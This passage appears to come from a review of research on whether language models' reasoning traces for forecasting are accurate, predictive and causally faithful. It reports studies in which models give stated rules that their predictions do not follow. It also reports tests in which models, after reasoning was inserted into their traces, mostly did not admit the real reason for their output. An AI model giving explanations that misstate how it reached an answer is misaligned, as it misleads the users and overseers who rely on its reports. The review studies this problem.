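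A bigger limitation is that the two audited systems are small. TimeOmni-1 starts from Qwen2.5-7B and TimeOmni-VL from BAGEL-7B. TimeOmni-1's training also rewarded correct answers and accurate forecasts without checking the intermediate statements. The audit is therefore good evidence about specialised systems of this size, but little evidence of how often a frontier model misdescribes a series.

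### Newer and larger models

The closest comparison comes from captions, which describe a series without forecasting it. *CaTS-Bench* (Zhou, Yashwante and colleagues, 2025) gave models real series from areas such as health, crime and retail, along with a plot and some background, and asked for a one-paragraph description. It extracted the mean, maximum, minimum and standard deviation that each caption stated and counted a figure as correct if it fell within 5% of the true value. It did not penalize captions for omitting a statistic. The table gives the share of stated figures that were correct.

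| Model | Mean | Maximum | Minimum | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 96.7% | 99.5% | 99.2% | 71.8% |
| TimeOmni-1 | 76.3% | 97.4% | 95.3% | 13.0% |
| ChatTS | 92.9% | 70.1% | 66.7% | 4.4% |

The large general-purpose models almost never misreport a maximum or minimum, which they can copy from the prompt. They do worse on the standard deviation, which they have to calculate. The scoring may exaggerate this weakness. The two common formulas for the standard deviation differ by more than 5% for series of ten values or fewer, so a model that used a different formula from the scorer's would be marked wrong. Six of the benchmark's domains have series that average fewer than ten values. This cannot explain the gap between TimeOmni-1 and Gemini, because the same scoring rule applied to both.

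TimeOmni-1's scores here are much higher than its 49.4% in the audit by Chen and colleagues, except on the standard deviation. The claims differ because a trace may also describe where a peak falls, whether a pattern repeats or when a trend began, and these are harder to get right than a maximum. For the shop series, a model could correctly report the highest value, 124, and still be wrong about whether sales were growing.

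Letting a model run code helps with the arithmetic. When Zhou and colleagues let QwenVL, a small open model, write and run programs for the task, the share of its stated means that were correct rose from 49.6% to 98.5%. A forecaster that computes its trend and seasonal averages with code should be less likely to base its plan on a wrong number.

Matching values to dates seems to be harder, although the evidence is shaky. Zhou and colleagues asked models to find the value at a given time in a series of only six values. GPT-5.1 got 46.7% right from the numbers, the same as the older GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But the researchers had kept only questions that another model, Qwen 2.5 Omni, had answered wrongly, which selects for ambiguous or faulty questions as well as difficult ones.

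General-purpose models did less well on charts. *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?* (2026) audited chart descriptions by GPT, Gemini and Llama models, which also labelled the basis of each claim. Of the 4,210 numbers in claims labelled as coming directly from the chart, 77.5% matched the data, so a model's label is not a reliable substitute for checking. The rate was close to 80% for Gemini and GPT, and 71% for Llama.

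No one appears to have done a comparable claim-by-claim audit of a frontier model's forecasting traces yet. The evidence from captions suggests that such a model would be far more accurate than TimeOmni-1 on figures it can copy, but would make more errors on quantities it has to work out than on those it copies. It is still unclear how often it would misjudge a trend or a regime change.

### True descriptions and the forecast

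A grounded trace can still be wrong if the data in the prompt are wrong. *Put the World Back* (2026) tested the recent model GLM-5.3-Flash on questions that combine a series with news events. When the researchers attached real dates to the wrong events, accuracy fell from 52% to 32%, and the model detected the mismatch in only about a third of runs. A trace that repeated the wrong dates would count as grounded because it would match the input.

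A description can also be true without coming from the data in front of the model. In the chart audit, a GPT model and a Gemini model described a scatterplot of penguin measurements as showing 342 birds, split into 151, 68 and 123 by species. The models are unlikely to have counted 342 overlapping dots. They probably recalled the numbers, since the plot shows a famous public dataset. Similarly, a correct remark about a series' usual winter peak might come from the history in the prompt or from training data about the series.

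Even when a model has read the series correctly, its forecast may not use what it wrote. For the original shop series, grounding can't show whether the model added 4 because of its trace's correct description of that rise or by continuing the pattern directly from the data.

A false statement about the data can reveal more about the computation than a true one. If the trace gives the yearly rise as 14 but the forecast still adds 4, the model did not apply the rise it stated, so that figure does not explain the forecast.

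## Whether a reader can predict the forecast from the trace

A shop owner could catch a mismatch like this by working out a forecast from the trace and comparing it with the model's numbers. Simulatability measures how accurately a reader who has the explanation can predict the model's output. It is a practical test of transparency because a reader can do it with only the text and the numbers, without access to the network. Many users also want an explanation to help them predict the model's output, since an owner who can anticipate its forecasts will notice when one is unusual.

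A reader may predict the forecast well without the explanation, so the measure should be compared with a baseline that leaves the explanation out. For example, anyone who has seen the shop's history would guess that the second quarter will be the highest again. *WeNLEX* (2026), a study of explanations for chest X-ray classifications, uses a second model to predict each label from the image alone, from the explanation alone and from both. The useful figure is how much the predictions improve when the explanation is added to the image.

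An explanation can also reveal the answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* avoids this problem by testing only explanations that highlight parts of the input, but the problem is hard to avoid with forecasting traces. If a trace ends with "so the forecast is 108, 128, 98, 118", the reader can predict the forecast perfectly but may learn nothing about what the model would do with another series.

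High simulatability doesn't show that a trace is faithful either. The copying model in the regime-change example would score perfectly, even though its trace has no effect on its forecast. And a faithful trace could score badly if it contained pages of arithmetic that no reader could follow.

### What "rising trend with yearly seasonality" leaves open

Suppose the model forecasts 108, 128, 98, 118 for the original shop series, and its trace contains only the phrase "rising trend with yearly seasonality". The table shows what different readers might predict from that phrase.

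| Reader's interpretation | Predicted forecast | Average distance from the model's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Last year plus 4 | 108, 128, 98, 118 | 0 |
| Last year plus 2, as growth slows | 106, 126, 96, 116 | 2 |
| Last year plus 8, as growth speeds up | 112, 132, 102, 122 | 4 |
| Yearly average up 4, seasonal swings half as large | 110.5, 120.5, 105.5, 115.5 | 5 |
| Last year plus 10 | 114, 134, 104, 124 | 6 |

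All five predictions fit the phrase. A reader with no trace who repeated last year's values would be off by 4, so the phrase could easily make a reader's prediction worse. The instruction "Add 4 to the same quarter of last year" is hardly longer than the phrase, and it determines the numbers.

Even a rule that predicts the model's forecast exactly for one series may fail on another. In the regime-change series, each quarter of the second year was 34 above the same quarter of the first. A reader who had learned "add 4" would predict 138, 158, 128, 148, while one who had learned "add the latest yearly rise" would predict 168, 188, 158, 178. Both rules give the same forecast for the original series, so the reader needs a second series to tell which one describes the model.

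### XForecast

*XForecast* (Aksu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) turned this idea into two scores for explanations of forecasts, apparently the first of their kind. It studied post-hoc explanations, but the same scores would work for reasoning traces.

Direct simulatability uses the original series. A forecaster produces a forecast, and a language model that sees the history and the forecast writes an explanation. GPT-4, standing in for a human reader, then receives the history and the explanation but not the forecast, and predicts the forecast using the LLMTime method. The score is the distance between GPT-4's prediction and the forecaster's forecast, so lower is better.

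Synthetic simulatability tests whether the explanation also applies to a similar series. GPT-4 turns the explanation into a short program that generates a new series with the same features. The forecaster forecasts this new series, and GPT-4 tries to predict that forecast from the new history and the original explanation.

Aksu and colleagues measured distance as a symmetric percentage error, which divides the difference between the prediction and the forecast by their average size. Predicting 112 when the forecast is 108 gives 4/110, or 0.036. They tested yearly series from three public collections with five forecasters, including ARIMA, the neural network DeepAR and the foundation model Moirai.

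Explanations brought GPT-4's predictions closer to the forecast in all 15 combinations of collection and forecaster, on both scores. For DeepAR on tourism data, for example, the distance on the direct score fell from 0.455 without an explanation to 0.291 with one. But an explanation of a random forecast also reduced the distance, to 0.341. Across the 15 combinations, explanations of random forecasts produced between 43% and 92% of the direct-score improvement that explanations of the actual forecast produced, and about two thirds on average.

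This is probably because the explanations use statistics calculated from the history, such as its trend and average, which help GPT-4 forecast sensibly whatever the forecaster did. Most of the gain therefore comes from understanding the data better, and only about a third comes from information about this particular forecast. Comparing a correct explanation with an explanation of a random forecast would measure transparency better than comparing it with no explanation.

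Aksu and colleagues also compared explanations written by five language models. GPT-4's were generally the best. Vicuna-7B's beat those of Llama-2-70B, which is ten times larger, in 28 of 30 comparisons. Aksu and colleagues conclude that numerical reasoning matters more than size. The results are good evidence that size isn't enough, but weaker evidence that numerical reasoning matters more, because they inferred that skill from other benchmarks and the five models differ in many other ways. GPT-4 was also the reader in every test, which may have favoured its own explanations.

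There is reason to doubt another of their conclusions, that forecasts by statistical methods are easier to explain than those by neural networks. The paper labels the supporting figures as direct scores, but they closely match the synthetic scores it reports elsewhere. In the original direct test, the forecasts of DeepAR, a neural network, were the easiest to predict on two of the three collections.

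In a small human study, participants drew predictions of 20 forecasts before and after reading an explanation. Explanations that the two scores rated useful improved their accuracy by 5%, and those rated not useful reduced it by 11%. This supports the scores, but the researchers used only examples on which both scores agreed, which were probably the clearest cases. Llama-3 predicted the forecasts worse with explanations than without them, so a simulatability score depends on the reader as well as the explanation.

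### Later tests of explanations

*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) added a counterfactual test, in which readers predict how the forecast would change if the input changed. XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, forecast a household's weekly electricity use. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 wrote explanations from SHAP values, which divide a prediction into contributions from each input. The same two models then acted as readers and predicted whether changes to three important inputs would raise the forecast, lower it or leave it about the same.

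The readers were right 53.3% of the time with the SHAP values alone and 57.9% with the written explanation as well, a difference that was not statistically significant. Guessing would give 33%. The explanation mostly repeated the SHAP values in words, so this result doesn't show how useful the text would be on its own.

Other recent work tests whether explanations are plausible. In *Using LLMs for Explainable, Data-Driven Insight Generation from Time Series*, Mundhra, Sato dos Santos and Benedikt (2026) generated explanations of forecasts for the NASDAQ-100 stock index and for freight rates, and measured their readability, contradictions and persuasiveness. A language model judged the NASDAQ explanations by OpenAI's o3 at least as persuasive as analysts' reports in every comparison, though o3 had written only five of them. A reader could find such an explanation convincing and still not know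 whether the forecast was for a rise of 1% or 5%.

### Checks of numbers against words

In an easier check, a judge sees both the trace and the forecast and decides whether they agree. *SEER* (Tan, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) calls this logic-to-number consistency. If the reasoning predicts a "sharp drop", the forecast must fall sharply. The paper's system, also called SEER, retrieves news events and learns from its past errors. With Grok-4.20-Reasoning as the judge, its output was compared with that of the same language models using ordinary news retrieval. The judge rated SEER better in 55.6% of cases and the alternative better in 16.9%. These were overall ratings based on four criteria, including the use of domain terms and the depth of analysis, so they don't show how often SEER's numbers matched its words.

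One of SEER's forecasts shows how much a stated magnitude helps. The last known price of a 64 GB memory product was $229.86. SEER's reasoning multiplied it by 1.78 at the next quarter boundary and then by 1.43 at the following one. A reader can use these multipliers to work out price levels of about $409 and $585, and compare them with the monthly forecasts.

*TFRBench* reports a separate score for logic-to-number consistency, from 1 to 5. Across its ten datasets, Gemini-3-Pro averaged between 3.8 and 4.9 when it reasoned without news retrieval, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged between 2.5 and 4.0. But Gemini-3-Pro was also the judge, so it may have given its own style of reasoning higher scores. A comparison with another judge found a high correlation (0.84), but two judges can rank outputs similarly even if one of them scores its own outputs more generously.

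Agreement between a trace and its forecast is weak evidence that the forecast is accurate. On hourly road traffic, Gemini-3-Pro scored 4.84 for consistency but only 2.48 for forecasting correctness. Similarly, the audit of TimeOmni-VL found that the model's answers usually matched conclusions it had reached by unsound reasoning.

Consistency scores also favour vague traces, which are easy to match to a forecast. Simulatability scores penalise vagueness, because the reader has to predict a number before seeing the forecast.

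### A stated rule that did not match the predictions

A stricter check is to turn the model's explanation into a rule and apply it. Garnelo and Czarnecki (2026) did this for classification in *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction*. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the coordinates and labels of 60 points on a plane and asked it to label every point on a 20-by-20 grid. The 20 tasks used patterns such as circles, spirals and checkerboards. They also asked the model to explain the rule it had used, and drew the boundary between labels that this rule implied.

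| Predictions fit the data | Stated rule fits the data | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 6 |
| Yes | No | 4 |
| No | No | 10 |

The four tasks in the middle row are the most informative because the model labelled the grid largely correctly but stated a rule that would have produced a different boundary. That rule therefore cannot account for the predictions. The ten failures are harder to interpret because a wrong rule could still match wrong predictions, and the study did not report how often this happened. The researchers also judged each fit by its general shape, not by a numerical threshold.

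Garnelo and Czarnecki found a better description of the predictions by comparing them with standard algorithms. Giving each grid point the label of its nearest example reproduced 91% of the model's answers across the 20 tasks. A reader who knew this rule could predict the model well without its explanation. But the rule describes only the model's behaviour, and it stopped working on tables with more columns, where none of 252 versions of standard methods matched more than 64.8% of the predictions.

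The study is indirect evidence about forecasting traces, because it used classification tasks and the model may have written its rule after making the predictions. It does show that a recent frontier model can make good predictions while giving a plausible rule that those predictions don't follow. A reader who checked only the predictions would miss the mismatch.

### Traces as information for a second model

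A trace that fails to explain a forecast may still contain useful information. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) used the text behind event forecasts to resolve contradictions between them. Suppose a model gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 50% chance of winning by at least 5%. These can't both be right, because every win by at least 5% is also a win by at least 1%. The smallest correction would set both to 45%. But if the text shows that the 50% relied on an outdated poll, lowering only that figure would make more sense.

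The forecaster was GPT-5.1 with web search. For each ForecastBench question, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related ones, such as the opposite question or versions with different thresholds, and GPT-5.1 answered them all separately. A smaller model fine-tuned for this then read the whole group of questions, probabilities and reasons, and revised the probabilities.

This improved the average Brier score by 9.3%, from 0.152 to 0.138. When the researchers removed the reasons and trained the second model on the questions and probabilities alone, the score improved by only 2.7%, though contradictions still fell by about 80%. The second model could therefore make the forecasts agree without the reasons, but needed them to identify which forecast was more accurate.

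Most of the gain in accuracy did not depend on related questions. In another version, the second model read ten separate attempts at the same question, which improved the score by 8.9%. Averaging ten attempts without reading their reasons improved it by 6.6%.

This is good evidence that the text contains information about the outcome that the probabilities lack, but not that the text caused the original forecasts. GPT-5.1 could have listed a relevant news report but given it no weight, and the second model could still have used it. If each probability had already fully reflected the evidence, the reasons would have added little, although some of the gain probably came from evidence that GPT-5.1 found in its other attempts.

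The text was not GPT-5.1's raw reasoning either. The prompt asked for a probability, then a brief explanation, up to five reasons on each side and the main uncertainties. Because the probability came first, the explanation was probably post hoc.

### Effects on people's judgement

An explanation can make people more confident without making them more accurate, a problem Lukassen and colleagues point to in earlier experiments on AI advice. Bansal and colleagues (2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations and did not improve how well people and AI performed together. Jesus and colleagues (2021) found that people who saw explanations of how much each input contributed were less accurate than people who saw only the raw data.

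Some results are more favourable. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered 12 questions about trust evaluation, which means estimating how far one party can rely on another. Explanations from a language model raised their accuracy by 29% and their confidence by 25%. But if the explanations revealed the model's answers, the volunteers could have become more accurate just by copying them, which would not help when the model was wrong.

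A better experiment includes wrong answers, so that participants gain nothing by accepting every answer. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) gave each participant four correct and four incorrect AI answers. Some groups saw only the answers, while others also saw the reasoning trace or a summary of it, among other conditions. This design can distinguish an increase in trust from an improvement in judgement.

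Lukassen and colleagues ran a similar test on their electricity forecasts, with language models instead of people as the readers. They replaced recent consumption figures with values unusually low for winter or unusually high for summer, and recalculated the forecasts. The readers then had to classify each forecast as reliable or not.

| Forecasts | Correct without an explanation | Correct with an explanation |
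|---|---|---|
| From the real data | 95.0% | 98.3% |
| From the altered data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Both changes occurred because readers with an explanation called more forecasts reliable. This helped slightly on the real data but did much more harm on the altered data. The explanations accurately described how the strange inputs had affected the forecast, but this seems to have made the inputs look normal.

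In another test, the readers estimated how large the forecast's error would be. Their average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without an explanation, 3.95 with the right one, and 3.90 with an explanation of a different week's forecast. Their accuracy barely changed. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that the mere presence of text raises confidence. The averages fit this conclusion, but the effect of the mismatched explanations fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051), and all the differences are small.

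People may react differently from GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. In the XForecast study, which is the closest to a direct test on people, participants had to predict a model's forecast, not decide whether to trust it. It is therefore still unclear whether a forecaster's reasoning trace helps people recognise a bad forecast.

### Summaries of the reasoning

Users may not see the trace. DeepSeek-R1 shows its reasoning in full, so Wang and colleagues could study it. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a model-written summary instead of the raw reasoning.

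A summary can leave out what a reader needs to predict the forecast. In the full trace for the shop, the model might compare a trend with a one-time step, reject the step, and add 4 to each of last year's values. A summary might read "Sales are growing and follow a seasonal pattern, which should continue." This is accurate, but it omits the size of the rise and the alternative the model rejected, so the reader is left with the five predictions in the table above.

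After a language model condenses a trace, the pipeline that produced the reference traces for *TFRBench* makes a new forecast from the summary and keeps the summary only if that forecast is still accurate. This check protects information that helps to predict the series, but the new forecast could be accurate and still differ from the original one. A tester could find out what a summary has removed about the model's own forecast by having one group of readers predict that forecast from the full trace and another group predict it from the summary.

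## Whether the reasoning affects the forecast

People may be able to predict a forecast from its trace even if the model would have made the same forecast without reasoning. To find out whether the reasoning affects the forecast, researchers have to remove or change it. Most studies remove it and compare how accurate the forecasts are with and without it.

### Accuracy with and without reasoning

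Researchers often borrow terms from psychology, calling approaches that answer directly "System 1" and those that reason first "System 2". *Evaluating System 1 vs. 2 Reasoning Approaches for Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting* compares them on data from eight domains. Reasoning helped more when text accompanied the series. For models with adjustable reasoning, low to moderate effort often gave the best balance.

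The most effective technique that needed no further training was self-consistency, in which a model answers the same question several times and software combines the answers. If one run forecasts 104 for the shop's first quarter and another 112, their average is 108. Combining forecasts can reduce random error whatever the traces contain, and the benchmark's researchers report that a version of the technique also helps foundation models, which write no text. A gain from self-consistency is therefore poor evidence that the reasoning itself matters.

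*LLM as Forecasting Planner* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on series that come with written context, such as notice of a plant shutdown. It compared a prompt that asked for the numbers directly with one that asked for reasoning first. On Context-is-Key, a benchmark whose texts contain information missing from the history, reasoning reduced the error of all four models. Qwen2.5-7B's error, measured with a score for probabilistic forecasts, fell from 0.267 to 0.220. That was lower than the errors of the time-series foundation models Chronos (0.274) and TimesFM (0.254), which did not see the text. The other three models did worse than both foundation models even with reasoning.

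On a second benchmark, Time-MMD, the average squared error of Llama-3.1-8B was above 600 even after reasoning, compared with 0.863 for TimesFM. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the worst failures mainly to wrong scales or units, such as confusing percentages with counts, rather than to wrong trends. In such cases, a trace could describe the trend correctly and still lead to a useless forecast.

They also added misleading sentences from other tasks to the Context-is-Key texts. The error rose by about 20% with the direct prompt and 29% with the reasoning prompt. Reasoning may make a model rely more on the text, including the parts it should ignore.

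*TimesJev* (Liu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) argues that models can answer many questions about time series without written reasoning. Its system calculates a few features of a series, such as the median, and a small model uses them to choose an answer in a single pass. The system was 89.8% accurate on questions about anomalies, human activities and similar topics. Qwen3.5-9B, which wrote about 1,500 tokens per question, scored 54.3%.

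Much of this difference comes from training, because TimesJev had learned from the benchmark's training questions and Qwen had not. After fine-tuning on those questions, Qwen answered in about seven tokens and scored 86.9%. The same kind of training raised the accuracy of Decider-4B, a model that never writes out reasoning, from 61.8% to 85.4%. The results therefore show only that a trained model can do well on questions like these without reasoning, not that reasoning is harmful. Liu and colleagues leave forecasting to future work.

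### TFRBench

*TFRBench* makes a bolder claim, that its reasoning is "causally effective". Its researchers produced a set of reference traces with several agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The process for each series was as follows:

1. A search agent looks on the web for relevant events, both during the history and during the forecast period.
2. A reasoning agent drafts a plan for the trend, the seasonality and the effects of events. The search agent checks the plan's assumptions.
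3. The reasoning agent writes five final versions of the plan.
4. A forecasting agent turns each version, together with the history, into numbers. It does not see the true outcome.
5. The software compares each forecast with the true outcome, and a verifier agent gives each plan a score from 1 to 5.
6. If the best forecast has a MASE of 1 or more, another agent writes feedback and the process repeats, for up to three rounds.

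The researchers kept a trace only if it scored at least 4 and its forecast had a MASE below 1, which they count as beating the seasonal-naive forecast. They report that direct forecasts beat the seasonal-naive forecast for about 40.2% of series on average, and forecasts guided by the traces did so for 56.6%.

The second figure may reflect how the traces were selected. Averaged over the ten datasets, the share of series with a passing trace is also 56.6%. On solar power, a trace passed for 193 of 274 series, or 70.4%, which is also the reported success rate with reasoning. The comparison appears to be between a direct forecast and the best of up to 15 forecasts, chosen with knowledge of the outcome.

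Retrying alone could produce a gain of this size. If each direct forecast had an independent 40.2% chance of success, at least one of two would succeed 64% of the time. Repeated attempts at the same series are not independent, so the real gain would be smaller. But a fair test would give direct forecasting the same number of attempts and the same method of selecting among them.

Success on the solar data rose from 39.1% after one round to 70.4% after three and 88.0% after six. The researchers argue from this rise that the feedback corrects errors systematically, but the rise is not evidence that the feedback works. Independent retries, each with a 39.1% chance of success, would do even better, reaching 77% after three rounds and 95% after six.

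The search for events also put information in the traces that no forecaster could have had. One solar plan included a tornado outbreak during the forecast period, with an instruction to cut output to between 10% and 30% of its expected level. This information probably accounts for little of the gain, and the selection by outcome is a more likely cause. When the researchers gave ordinary models the future events in 100 cases, the average MASE fell only from 1.78 to 1.76.

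One of the published examples is better evidence that the traces affected the forecasts. The reasoning agent wrote five similar plans for the same series of Apple share prices and trading volumes. In all five, it predicted that prices would level off, that the weekly pattern would continue, and that volume would fall back after a recent spike. The forecasts made from these plans had MASE scores of 0.106, 0.250, 0.776, 1.807 and 1.859. The history was the same each time and the forecasting agent used no random sampling, so differences between the plans probably caused the differences between the forecasts.

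But according to the verifier, the two worst forecasts contained huge new spikes in volume that contradicted their plans. The text seems to have affected the numbers, but not in a way that matched its meaning, which is a weaker relationship than causal dependence.

A summary of *TFRBench* for general readers makes the weaker claim that better reasoning is "strongly associated" with better forecasts. Even this association is partly a product of the scoring, because the judge that rates the reasoning has access to the true future values.

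The benchmark also includes a comparison without any selection, in which models forecast either directly or after reasoning. The table gives the MASE for two models on six of the datasets.

| Dataset | Gemini 3 Pro, direct | Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning | Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1.037 | 0.834 | 0.965 | 0.814 |
| Electricity use | 1.180 | 1.070 | 1.653 | 1.571 |
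| Grocery sales | 0.910 | 0.798 | 0.824 | 0.822 |
| Road traffic | 0.831 | 1.077 | 1.487 | 1.458 |
| Taxi trips | 0.677 | 1.147 | 2.321 | 1.837 |
| Amazon share prices | 0.715 | 1.114 | 0.817 | 0.870 |

Reasoning increased Gemini's error on the Amazon data from 0.715 to 1.114. The researchers blame "narrative bias", their term for invented causal stories that make a forecast worse, and say that it mainly affects series with a lot of randomness, such as share prices. The other results don't fit this explanation well. Reasoning harmed Gemini's forecasts of taxi trips even more, although these trips follow strong daily and weekly patterns, but it improved Claude's forecasts of the same trips. And when Gemini also looked up past events and predicted future ones, its error on the Amazon data fell to 0.701, even though these events gave it more material for causal stories.

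The two prompts differed in more than the request to reason. The direct prompt asked for a quick continuation of a "raw numerical sequence", while the reasoning prompt also reminded the model to check the scale of its numbers. The models ran with their default settings, so they may have reasoned in hidden text even when the prompt told them not to. If so, the comparison measures the effect of adding written reasons to hidden reasoning.

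### Extra computation

Even if a clean comparison found that reasoning improved the forecasts, the improvement might come from the extra computation rather than the content of the traces. A language model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a model that writes 1,000 tokens before its forecast performs 1,000 more passes through the network. It can use internal results from all of those passes when it writes the forecast.

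Suppose a model writes several paragraphs about the history of retail before it forecasts the shop's sales. During the forward passes that produce this text, the network could be comparing quarters and estimating the yearly rise. The forecast would then be better than a direct one, but replacing every statement about retail with its opposite would not change it. In the notation P(Y | Z, X, C), having some trace Z would improve the forecast Y, regardless of the trace's content.

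*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen et al., 2023) tested whether extra computation alone improves a model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. It replaced each reasoning trace with a row of dots, up to the length of the longest trace for that question, which gave the model extra passes through the network but no useful words. Accuracy did not improve on any of the eight tasks, and it fell slightly on some.

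This is good evidence that extra computation alone did not explain the benefit of reasoning for that model, which had 175 billion parameters. It is weaker evidence about current models, which developers have trained to reason at length. A model may also use dots poorly because it rarely saw long rows of them in training, yet still do computation that the text doesn't show when it writes ordinary sentences. A more direct way to test whether the content of a trace matters is to change the content while keeping the length similar.

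### Truncated traces and inserted mistakes

In another experiment, Lanham and colleagues cut each trace short after each sentence in turn and made the model answer from what remained. If the model gives the same answer after one sentence as after five, the last four probably made no difference. Removing the whole trace produces a forced answer, which researchers also use to study event forecasts.

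The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school-level science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra problems.

They also inserted mistakes into the reasoning traces. In one question, 30% of a population owned a television, and 24% of those owners had at least four. The correct answer is 24% of 30%, or 7.2%. A second model changed the 24% in the trace to 20%, and the original model continued from there. It calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67%. The question still contained the correct 24%, so the model had followed its trace rather than the data in the prompt.

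These experiments also show that accuracy is a poor guide to whether reasoning affects the answer, because a model can follow its reasoning to worse answers as well as better ones. Reasoning improved accuracy on a set of logic questions by only about one percentage point, yet the answers depended on the traces more than they did in any other task except algebra. On a text-completion task, reasoning reduced accuracy by almost five points, but the traces still influenced some answers. The large rise in error in Gemini's taxi forecasts may likewise mean that the model followed its reasoning closely.

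Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their traces for most tasks, and that models relied less on them for easier addition problems. They suggest that models rely more on reasoning when they can't do the task without it. If forecasting works the same way, a model's forecast might not depend on the trace when a series repeats every week, but might depend on it when a news report implies that the pattern will change. An average over many series would hide this difference.

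### Swapped and reversed traces in Time-R1

For numeric forecasts, Zhou and colleagues ran a more direct test with their model Time-R1. They used two datasets from electricity transformers, ETTh1 and ETTm2, and one of wind measurements, and compared the model's normal forecasts with three alternatives:

- **No reasoning.** They trained another version of the model with a reward that no longer encouraged it to reason, so it wrote only the forecast.
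- **Swapped trace.** They kept the history but replaced the model's trace with one it had written for another sample from the same dataset. The text was fluent but described the wrong series.
- **Reversed trace.** They rewrote the trace so that its main conclusions were wrong, while keeping its format and style. Rising trends became falling trends, seasonality became weaker or disappeared, and descriptions of volatility and level shifts changed to their opposites.

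The table gives the mean squared error of the normal forecasts and the percentage increase in each alternative.

| Dataset | Error with the original trace | No reasoning | Swapped trace | Reversed trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 5.88 | +3.2% | +10.9% | +14.1% |
| ETTm2 | 5.67 | +4.3% | +11.5% | +15.1% |
| Wind | 1,354 | +6.9% | +17.5% | +22.3% |

The increases without reasoning are small, and they come from comparing two separately trained models. Randomness in training alone can make two models differ by a few percent, and Zhou and colleagues report no measure of that variation here. The version without reasoning had also learned to forecast without a trace, so its results show how well a model can do with no trace, but they can't show how much Time-R1 uses the trace it writes.

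The other two tests avoid this problem because they keep the same model and history and change only the trace. The error rose on all three datasets, which is good evidence that Time-R1's forecasts respond to the preceding text. Zhou and colleagues are probably right to conclude that the content of the reasoning can influence the forecast.

It is less clear how much of the response comes from the meaning of the text. Time-R1 was trained on traces that came with the series they described, so a trace that contradicts the history is unlike its training data. Such a trace might make the forecasts erratic even if the model never applies the stated trend. The reversed traces harmed the forecasts more than the swapped ones, which suggests that meaning matters, but the difference is only three to five percentage points. A swapped trace may also have been partly correct, since two samples from the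 same electricity dataset can easily share a daily pattern.

The effects on error are also small compared with those of other inputs. When Zhou and colleagues left the timestamps out of the prompt, the error rose by 54% to 108% on the same three datasets. But the increase in error is a misleading way to compare how strongly a forecast depends on different inputs.

### What an increase in squared error can hide

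A calculation with the shop's quarterly sales shows the problem. Suppose the original trace correctly gives the yearly rise as 4, and the model forecasts 108, 128, 98 and 118. Suppose also that the errors (forecast minus actual value) over many such forecasts average zero and have a mean square of 36.

A tester now changes the trace so that it states a yearly fall of 4. A model that follows the new trace subtracts 4 from last year's values and forecasts 100, 120, 90, 110. Every value is 8 lower than before, so an error of e becomes e − 8, and its square is

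(e − 8)² = e² − 16e + 64.

The average of e² is 36 and the average of e is zero, so the new mean squared error is 36 + 64 = 100, an increase of 178%.

Time-R1's increases of 14% to 22% are smaller than this, but they don't establish that its forecasts depend only weakly on the reasoning, because very different behaviours can produce the same increase. The next table shows this for the shop.

| How the model responds to the reversed trend | Average shift in the forecast | New mean squared error | Increase |
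|---|---|---|---|
| Follows it completely | −8 | 100 | 178% |
| Moves 28% of the way | −2.25 | 41 | 14% |
| Follows it completely in 8% of forecasts and ignores it in the rest | −0.64 | 41 | 14% |
| Ignores it, but makes unrelated random errors with a mean square of 5 | 0 | 41 | 14% |
| Follows it completely, but its original forecasts were 4 too high on average | −8 | 36 | 0% |

In the last row, the original forecasts were on average 4 too high and the new ones are 4 too low. The error is the same size, even though the trace completely controls the trend. If the original forecasts had been further above the true values, the false trace would have made them more accurate.

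Real series also differ from the shop's. If the yearly rise were 1 instead of 4, fully reversing the trend would shift the forecast by only 2 and raise the squared error by 11%. So a model that follows its trace completely could show a 14% increase on series with weak trends. The calculation also can't be applied directly to Time-R1, because the rewritten traces changed the seasonality and volatility as well as the trend, and a reversed trend would move later values further than earlier ones.

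A better measure is the signed shift, which is how far the forecast moves and in which direction. In the shop example, the reversed trace implies a shift of −8. Dividing the actual average shift by −8 gives 100% for a model that follows the trace completely, 28% for one that partly follows it, and 0% for one that only becomes erratic. This measure does not use the true outcome, so a bias in the original forecasts can't distort it.

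Zhou and colleagues report only squared errors for this experiment, so it is unclear whether Time-R1's forecasts moved in the direction of the reversed conclusions. A follow-up could change the rise stated in a trace by known amounts, run each version many times to average out random variation, and measure how far the forecast shifts. It could also reword traces without changing their meaning to measure how much phrasing alone affects the forecast.

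### Sentences inserted into a trace

A March 2026 test measured whether changing a model's reasoning changed its output in the intended direction, but it used lists instead of forecasts. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open reasoning models 50 questions such as "List the five greatest scientists of the 20th century." For each question, they chose an item that almost always appeared in the answer, such as Albert Einstein. They then inserted a few sentences into the model's reasoning stating a decision to leave that item out.

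Some insertions gave an extreme reason, such as a hatred of humans, and others gave a plausible one, such as pseudoscientific groups' misuse of Einstein's name. Hao and colleagues then asked the model why it had not mentioned the item. A language model judged whether the reply disclosed the inserted reason.

| Model | Item listed, no insertion | Item listed, extreme reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Extreme reason admitted | Plausible reason admitted |
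|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
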